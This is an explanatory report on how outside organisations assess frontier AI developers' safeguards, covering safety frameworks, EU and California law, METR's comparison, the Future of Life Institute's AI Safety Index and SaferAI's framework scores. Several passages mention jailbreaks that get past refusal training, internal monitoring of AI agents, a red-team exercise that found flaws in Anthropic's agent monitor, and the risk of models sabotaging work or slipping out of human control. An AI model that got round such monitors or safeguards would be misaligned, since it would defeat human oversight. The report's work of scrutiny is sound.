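# How Civil-Society Organisations Assess the Safeguards of Frontier AI Developers

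## What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The abilities that make these models useful to programmers and biologists could also help someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus, and a model that works on its own for hours could do damage that nobody asked for. Developers try to keep their models from causing harm, and any measure they take to do so is called a safeguard. Many have also published a policy on how they will handle the most severe risks, but they write these policies themselves and mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to them. Non-profit and policy organisations check from outside by reading the policies, grading the companies, testing the products and complaining in public when a company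 seems to have broken a promise.

### The main safeguards

Users encounter refusal training more often than any other safeguard. A developer trains the model on many examples of requests to decline, so that it refuses, for example, to explain how to build a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that this method changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Someone who can retrain the model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo the refusal training. Ordinary users can sometimes get past it with a "jailbreak", such as rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

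Filters are programs, separate from the model, that read the user's message or the model's answer and can block either one. They catch some of the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. For example, if a user disguises a question about nerve gas as a chemistry exercise and the model begins to answer, an output filter can cut the answer short.

Monitoring can cover many exchanges. A developer might notice that a user has asked for the separate parts of a single cyberattack over three weeks, and suspend the account. Developers also monitor their own models when they use them internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass doubtful cases to more powerful automated investigators. The aim is to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates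 that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Developers can also secure the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing requests. A developer might therefore encrypt them and restrict access to a few employees. Finally, a developer can give some users earlier or fuller access than others. It might release a model to a small group of vetted testers before the public, or answer a verified vaccine laboratory's questions in full while giving an anonymous account only partial answers.

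Developers combine these measures because none is fully reliable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections against misuse after public release. Outsiders can see some safeguards much more easily than others. Anyone with an account can test refusals and filters in an afternoon. Monitoring is visible to them only when the company acts on it, and they can see very little of the security of the weights unless it fails.

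### Inside a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its models need as their abilities grow. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, a stated safeguard will be in place before the company goes further. In late 2025, Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models against this threshold, and a model that crosses it needs stronger security and stronger limits on use.

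OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model with High capability could widen an existing route to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open a new route, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical for cybersecurity. This means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In response, OpenAI isolated its test environments, tightened protection of the weights, extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. It then announced a two-week pause in one type of training for its newest models and put its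 largest planned training run on hold, citing both Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Here the conditional promise worked about as its designers intended, but this account comes entirely from OpenAI. The company set the threshold, interpreted the test results and chose the safeguards. It promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but a reader of its announcements cannot confirm that the paused work stopped. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly complains that the April 2026 version of that competitor's policy still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

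METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of what these policies contain. METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it helped invent the format it is surveying by proposing such policies in 2023. In December 2025 it found twelve published policies and checked each for nine elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
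|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will prevent theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will limit misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests will bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
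| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who will oversee the policy | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies say how they will revise their policies, but four (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) name no condition under which they would stop developing a model. The low count for elicitation may matter more than it looks, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities underestimates them. The model then appears not to have crossed the threshold, and the company never has to act on its promise. METR's table records only whether an element is present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. SaferAI, another non-profit, has scored the quality of the same twelve companies' policies. Some of the policies have since changed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework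 between May 2024 and April 2026.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the second that December. When METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first appeared, there were three detailed policies to compare.

A summit in Seoul led more developers to publish safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, under which sixteen companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised public transparency, except where details would increase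 risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as civil society play in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework.

The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of these had published a framework by the end of 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other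 two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices.

Two laws have since made part of the promise a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those of large-scale harm. A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one accepted way to comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) commits signatories to write a framework, carry it out, and check at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August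 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind providers that don't sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

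The American counterpart is a state law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The European maximum is far higher, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

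SB 53 lists the topics that a developer's framework must address and leaves the content largely to the company, but it penalises a company that breaks its own framework. This combination figures in many of the disputes between developers and their critics. It makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A developer may also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives outside readers more leverage, because a gap between a company's framework and its conduct can now be an offence. However, only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so critics have to persuade an official to act.

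Under both regimes, the most detailed evidence also goes to officials. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework, while under the Code companies publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In California, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. They also send the Office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these incident reports and summaries from public-records requests. From 2027 the public will get an annual digest of the incidents with the names removed.

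### Who does the checking

The civil-society organisations that assess developers' safeguards work in different ways. Research non-profits such as METR employ technical staff who run experiments on models and write methods that others can reuse, often with a developer's cooperation. Watchdogs such as The Midas Project track what companies have promised and publicise apparent breaches, which takes patience and good records more than technical skills. Consumer and child-safety groups focus on the people who use a product. They examine what a chatbot tells a 13-year-old, for example, and seldom examine weapons-related thresholds. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI compare rules and draft recommendations for legislators. Several organisations do more than one of these jobs, and the Future of Life Institute both grades companies and campaigns for regulation. The Frontier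 Model Forum differs from all of these groups because it represents the developers, but its reports are useful on how safeguards work.

Independence is a matter of degree. Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. METR discloses on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. Such access creates less dependence than a salary would, but an organisation that needs it again next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

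### Four kinds of evidence

Most outside review starts from published documents: frameworks, system cards (the reports that developers publish with a new model), and older versions of both. Readers can use these to establish exactly what a company promised, whether a threshold is specific enough for anyone to tell when a model has crossed it, and what the company quietly dropped between versions. The documents alone don't show what happened inside the company. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the view of the independent experts behind the International AI Safety Report that companies carry out their frameworks unevenly and that outsiders have difficulty verifying the commitments. Companies can also start disclosing less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model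 Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

Surveys can fill some of the gaps. A reviewer sends every company the same questions, such as who has the authority to stop a release or how an employee can report a danger, and gets answers that no public document contains. The answers are self-reported, and firms with something to hide are presumably the most likely to leave a question blank. SB 53 may have made the answers somewhat more reliable, because it forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management. The law's wording does not limit the ban to official filings, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

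Outsiders can test public products without the developer's permission. A researcher opens an account, types requests and records the replies. If a chatbot gives self-harm instructions to a researcher posing as a child, its safeguards have failed, whatever the developer has promised. Such a test shows how the product behaved with those prompts on those days, but rarely which layer of safeguards failed, and the company may have changed the model by the time the results are published. A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one because it depends on how hard the testers tried. Stanford HAI reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use on the AILuminate safety benchmark, but all the models did worse against jailbreaks. Outsiders cannot run these tests on models that a company uses only internally.

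Outsiders can test a company's internal safeguards only if the company gives them access. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary of the exercise. A customer could not have run this test. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this kind of access can test whether a safeguard exists and works inside the company. But the company decides whom to admit, what to show them and for how long, and confidentiality terms can limit what they publish. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses, but a non-profit needs the company's consent.

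## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is a report card on how AI companies handle safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes a new edition roughly every six months. Its staff collect evidence about each company, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign grades from A+ to F. In the first edition, in 2024, seven experts graded six companies. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and grades nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and three companies failed.

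### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute's staff chose the companies in April 2026, mostly by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard. They also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why they added the French company Mistral. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in very advanced AI.

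The staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators, which fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company runs for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check them.
- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, military work and the company's record of incidents.
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of the published policy, judged on indicators borrowed from SaferAI.
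- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary schemes it joins and how it lobbies.

The evidence runs up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, such as system cards, research papers and news reports. On 20 April the institute also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters they seldom make public. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing policies, and others cover any financial ties between a company and its outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI) replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

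Staff arranged all this in grading sheets, with one entry per company for each indicator. The sheet on biological and chemical risk shows how uneven the evidence was. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, staff listed nine kinds of evaluation, including 350 unpublished virology questions and a set of 52 laboratory protocols on which a dozen scientists with PhDs had set a baseline. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, they reported that nine biologists and two chemists had probed the model for help with weapons. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". Each domain also included a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

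Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The standards are absolute, so every company could in principle earn an A. A company earns a D in governance, for example, if its roles are vague and it has few channels for reporting a problem.

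The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat the absence of an outside audit as decisive while another cared more about the company's own tests. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count for as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between B and D.

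### The grades

| Company | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
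| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall scores cannbe reproduced from the Summer 2026 domain grades. On the institute's scale, a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7 and a C+ 2.3. Anthropic's six grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute published an overall score of 2.66.

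Rounding can explain the gap, because the institute appears to round down when it turns a number into a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet the company got a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although it was only 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 became an F although a D- starts at 0.7. If the institute assigns domain letters the same way, Anthropic's C+ in risk assessment represents a score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and its B+ in information sharing a score from 3.3 to just under 3.7. Its six unrounded domain scores could then average anywhere from 2.55 to almost 2.90, a range that includes 2.66. The same explanation fits the other eight companies. In every case, the published score is 0.06 to 0.31 higher than the average of the letters.

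So the numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades, especially to changes over time. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C since the Winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its score fell by only 0.03. That is far too small to mean anything, given that two of the eight Winter reviewers had left, Trager had joined, and the institute had added two indicators on incidents and military use. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores also barely changed.

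Scores changed more further down the table. Meta gained 0.22 and was the only company to improve. xAI lost 0.52 and dropped from fourth place to seventh, which the institute made one of its main findings. DeepSeek lost slightly more, 0.55, but got much less attention. I expect some of these changes came from changes in the panel, but three changes of personnel probably don't fully explain drops of half a point.

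Anthropic's grade in the safety framework domain rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The two judgements are compatible, because a framework can be the most detailed in the industry and still contain a weaker promise than before. But a reader who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

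The institute's text is also inconsistent with its table in places. According to the summary of findings, no company exceeds C- in existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The summary's claim is literally true, but it suggests that a company got a C-. Krishan (2026) repeats the misleading C- ceiling in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. The results chapter also gives OpenAI an overall C+, but the table gives it a C. The table is the safer source in both cases because its letter grades match the published scores.

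### What the reviewers found lacking

The most common complaint is about capability thresholds. Most companies describe them in words, so outsiders can't tell what test result would require the company to add safeguards. The reviewers want numbers tied to levels of risk. xAI's framework shows that numbers alone are not enough. It contains quantitative thresholds, but according to the reviewers, xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

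Almost no company gets a truly independent check of its safety tests. The reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic and no formal audit at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind and OpenAI use outside testers but pay them, and other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing relates to internal deployment. The testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, too late to prevent any damage the model might have done inside the company during that time.

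It is also often unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. The reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment against executives' wishes. They found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and that xAI has not named a decision-maker.

The companies received their lowest grades for existential safety, which six of the nine failed. The reviewers concluded that even the top three have no explicit strategy for controlling AI that is more capable than people, and that these three score higher mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. Much of the research concerns interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal workings, and one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention".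 That is a fair criticism of a company that has no plan for what to do after it detects a problem, but a weaker one of interpretability itself, since a developer can hardly prevent a kind of deception it cannot detect.

The reviewers' standards in this domain are very demanding. In comments published with the Winter edition, Russell asked for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. Nobody knows how to demonstrate such a figure for an AI model. Readers may find the Ds and Fs harsh or generous, depending on how likely and how serious they think a loss of control would be.

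The recommendations follow from these findings, and the institute addresses them to each company separately:

- Anthropic should restore its earlier pause commitment, replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, put as much effort into prevention as into detection, and set stronger limits on military use of its models.
- OpenAI should end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, and promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.
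- Google DeepMind should appoint an executive risk officer, commission independent audits, state who can halt a deployment, and reverse its own retreat on pausing.
- Meta should protect whistleblowers better, stop enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, and set up audits of its framework.

The institute also wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. It asks OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their lobbying match what they say about safety. It gives the lower-ranked companies more basic advice, telling Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a framework and xAI to build a substantial safety team.

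### Grading what companies disclose

The institute is open about the main weakness of its method. It cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official documents are truthful. It also cannot easily tell whether a company does little about safety or just publishes little about it. DeepSeek's F in risk assessment might mean that the company runs no tests for dangerous abilities, or that it runs them but publishes nothing about them. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. In governance, some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

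It is reasonable to mark companies down for silence, because a company that keeps its tests secret gives the public no reason to trust it, and a grade that ignored this would reward secrecy. But the index then measures how much evidence of safety a company has offered, rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster. For example, the security of model weights is among the most important safeguards, but the institute does not assess what companies spend on it because they rarely disclose this.

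Another problem is the index's reliance on benchmarks. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are scores on standard benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, which measure how a model answers a fixed set of test questions. They are weak evidence of what happens when a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot for months. The Future of Life Institute concedes that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates the harm, and it describes benchmark results as a floor.

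The new indicator on incidents is useful because it lets reviewers consider evidence such as lawsuits over suicides that families attribute to chatbots, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over child safety. But the index has no fixed weights, so nobody outside the panel can tell how far good benchmark results offset wrongful-death claims like those against OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both received a C.

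The panel seems to have applied the military indicator unevenly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which they criticised over a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know how the military used the system. Anthropic still got the best grade in the domain.

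The grades also go out of date quickly. The reviewers assessed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but by the end of June, before the institute had published the index, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The institute's own stake

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other records whether the company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

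In the index, the institute describes the statement as an open letter with a broad coalition of supporters, but its definition of the indicator doesn't mention that the institute organised it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) identified the institute as the organiser on the day of the launch, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announced the initiative on the institute's behalf. A company can therefore improve its grade by supporting a political campaign run by the organisation that commissions the grading. Someone who agrees with the campaign could still think that this indicator should be removed.

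If a reviewer gave all ten information-sharing indicators equal weight, each would make up a tenth of the domain and a sixtieth of the overall score, so moving from an F to an A on either of the two indicators would add about 0.07. This would not change the order of the top four companies, which are at least 0.27 apart, but it could matter lower down. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, so answering the survey, as it did for the Winter edition, might have raised its F to a D-. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. It had answered the survey, and its chief executive had signed the statement, which no other company's leadership had done.

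The survey is better justified than the statement because its answers give reviewers information they can use in other domains. But a company that refuses to answer may therefore lose marks twice, once for refusing and again wherever its answers would have filled a gap.

The institute says that it selected the panel's reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Revanur's group, Encode, campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators is how companies engage with AI regulation. Encode also received a $250,000 general-support grant from the institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists the grant among that year's awards. Russell signed the Superintelligence Statement. Axios cautioned in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that several panel members have significant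 concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly. A panel of worried people will probably give every company lower grades, which affects the absolute level more than the ranking. The institute does not seem to favour its past supporters. Elon Musk backed it early on, and his company xAI got an F. Still, publishing each reviewer's grades would let readers check whether the results depend on one or two people, and the institute could easily disclose the grant beside Revanur's biography.

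### Replies from the companies, and what they changed

Few companies have engaged with the details of the Index. After the Winter edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", and OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and research and tests its models rigorously, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic response, "Legacy media lies". None of the three disputed a particular grade.

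Mistral made a more substantial objection to the Summer 2026 edition, telling Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which a company can hardly do once it has released the weights. But Mistral could release its weights and still publish a safety framework, answer a survey and explain how it would deal with extreme risks. It did none of these, and the omissions account for much of its failure. xAI also failed, even though its leading models are closed.

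Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies, citing responses from more than half of them. Participation has grown since the early editions but has levelled off. Five of eight companies answered for Winter 2025 and five of nine for Summer 2026, with Meta joining the respondents and xAI dropping out.

Whistleblowing policies offer better evidence of change. Only OpenAI had published one by the Summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the Winter edition, the institute credited Anthropic with promising to publish its own, and Anthropic had done so by Summer 2026. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark also mentioned Google's greater openness about its policy as an improvement, although Google DeepMind still had not published the policy by the following summer. Both the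 index and SB 53, which also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, may well have encouraged these steps.

Meta's conduct matches the institute's advice most closely. In December 2025 the institute told it to answer the survey, explain its evaluation methods and publish more about its models. By June 2026, Meta had answered the survey and published a detailed safety report on its model Muse Spark, though it still had not signed the EU's Code of Practice. Here too, the advice may not be the cause, since the reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk had shifted after a change of leadership.

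There is little sign of progress on the harder recommendations. The institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measurable thresholds in December and asked all three again in July. Companies have also regressed on human uplift trials, which measure whether people with access to a model get further on a dangerous task than people without it. These trials measure risk much more directly than a written test does. In Summer 2025 the institute praised Anthropic as the only company to run them for biological risk, but in the Winter edition it criticised Anthropic for leaving them out of its latest assessment. By Summer 2026 the reviewers found no company that had run one on the flagship model they were grading, although Google DeepMind's entry included preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial, drawn from its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

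## SaferAI's scoring of twelve published safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a French non-profit that wants AI companies to manage risk as carefully as airlines and nuclear power plants do. SaferAI has rated AI companies since 2024, and its most detailed assessment covers the twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores each framework from 0 to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and eight of the twelve got 20% or less.

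This scoring is much narrower than the AI Safety Index. SaferAI's researchers read one document per company, its safety framework, and ignored system cards, research papers and incidents. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card may only record what the company did once. Counting everything would also have favoured companies that publish a lot. But they examined each framework in far more detail, and anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the passage and the reasoning behind it.

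### How SaferAI scores a framework

The researchers used 65 criteria, which SaferAI had adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification: how the company classifies known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
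- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and how the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

Every criterion has a checklist. One checklist covers whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. The scorer then chooses one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and one that addresses it with sparse detail gets 25%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

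The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. They published each score with supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggestion for improvement, which came to over 100,000 words. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then checked that they had scored the companies consistently, but there was no outside panel.

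### Risk indicators and control indicators

Much of the scoring depends on two concepts that SaferAI borrowed from older industries. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, usually by its result on a test of some dangerous ability. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. A good framework pairs the two, so that when the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must also reach a stated level.

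In a hypothetical example, a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model causes over $500 million in economic damage. The company studies how criminals might use the model and concludes that an unprotected model would exceed this limit if it could solve half the problems on an expert-level hacking test, so it makes that score its risk threshold. It also concludes that the risk would stay within the limit if fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, so it makes that rate its control threshold. A new model then solves 55% of the hacking problems, and testers jailbreak it in 4% of their attempts. The company has to stop until it has reduced the jailbreak success rate to below 1%.

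An outside auditor could check both measurements. The public would also notice if the company later raised the permitted jailbreak rate from 1% to 5%, but it can hardly notice a change in what a company privately considers "acceptable".

None of the twelve frameworks contains a complete chain of this kind, though some have parts of one. OpenAI has an unusually precise risk threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches it if, for several months, it produces advances as large as the step from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. But OpenAI doesn't state how secure the model's weights would then have to be. Google DeepMind is stronger on this point because it matches its capability thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and explains some of the matches. No company says how often its safeguards against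 misuse may fail.

### The results

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
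| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 28% | 47% |

Each overall score is the average of the four dimension scores. For Anthropic, (49 + 41 + 21 + 26) / 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%. The same calculation reproduces every company's total. The study's text sometimes gives figures that differ from the table, such as a governance score of 42% for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. These are probably left over from an earlier draft, and the table is the safer source.

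Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, and only slightly lower on treating them. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic about 29%. Someone who thinks safeguards matter more than governance could therefore reasonably reverse the top two places.

The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score that any of the twelve achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. It is 51%, nearly three times the median. Stelling and colleagues use this figure to answer the objection that their standards are impossible to meet, since at least one company has already written down each of the practices behind it.

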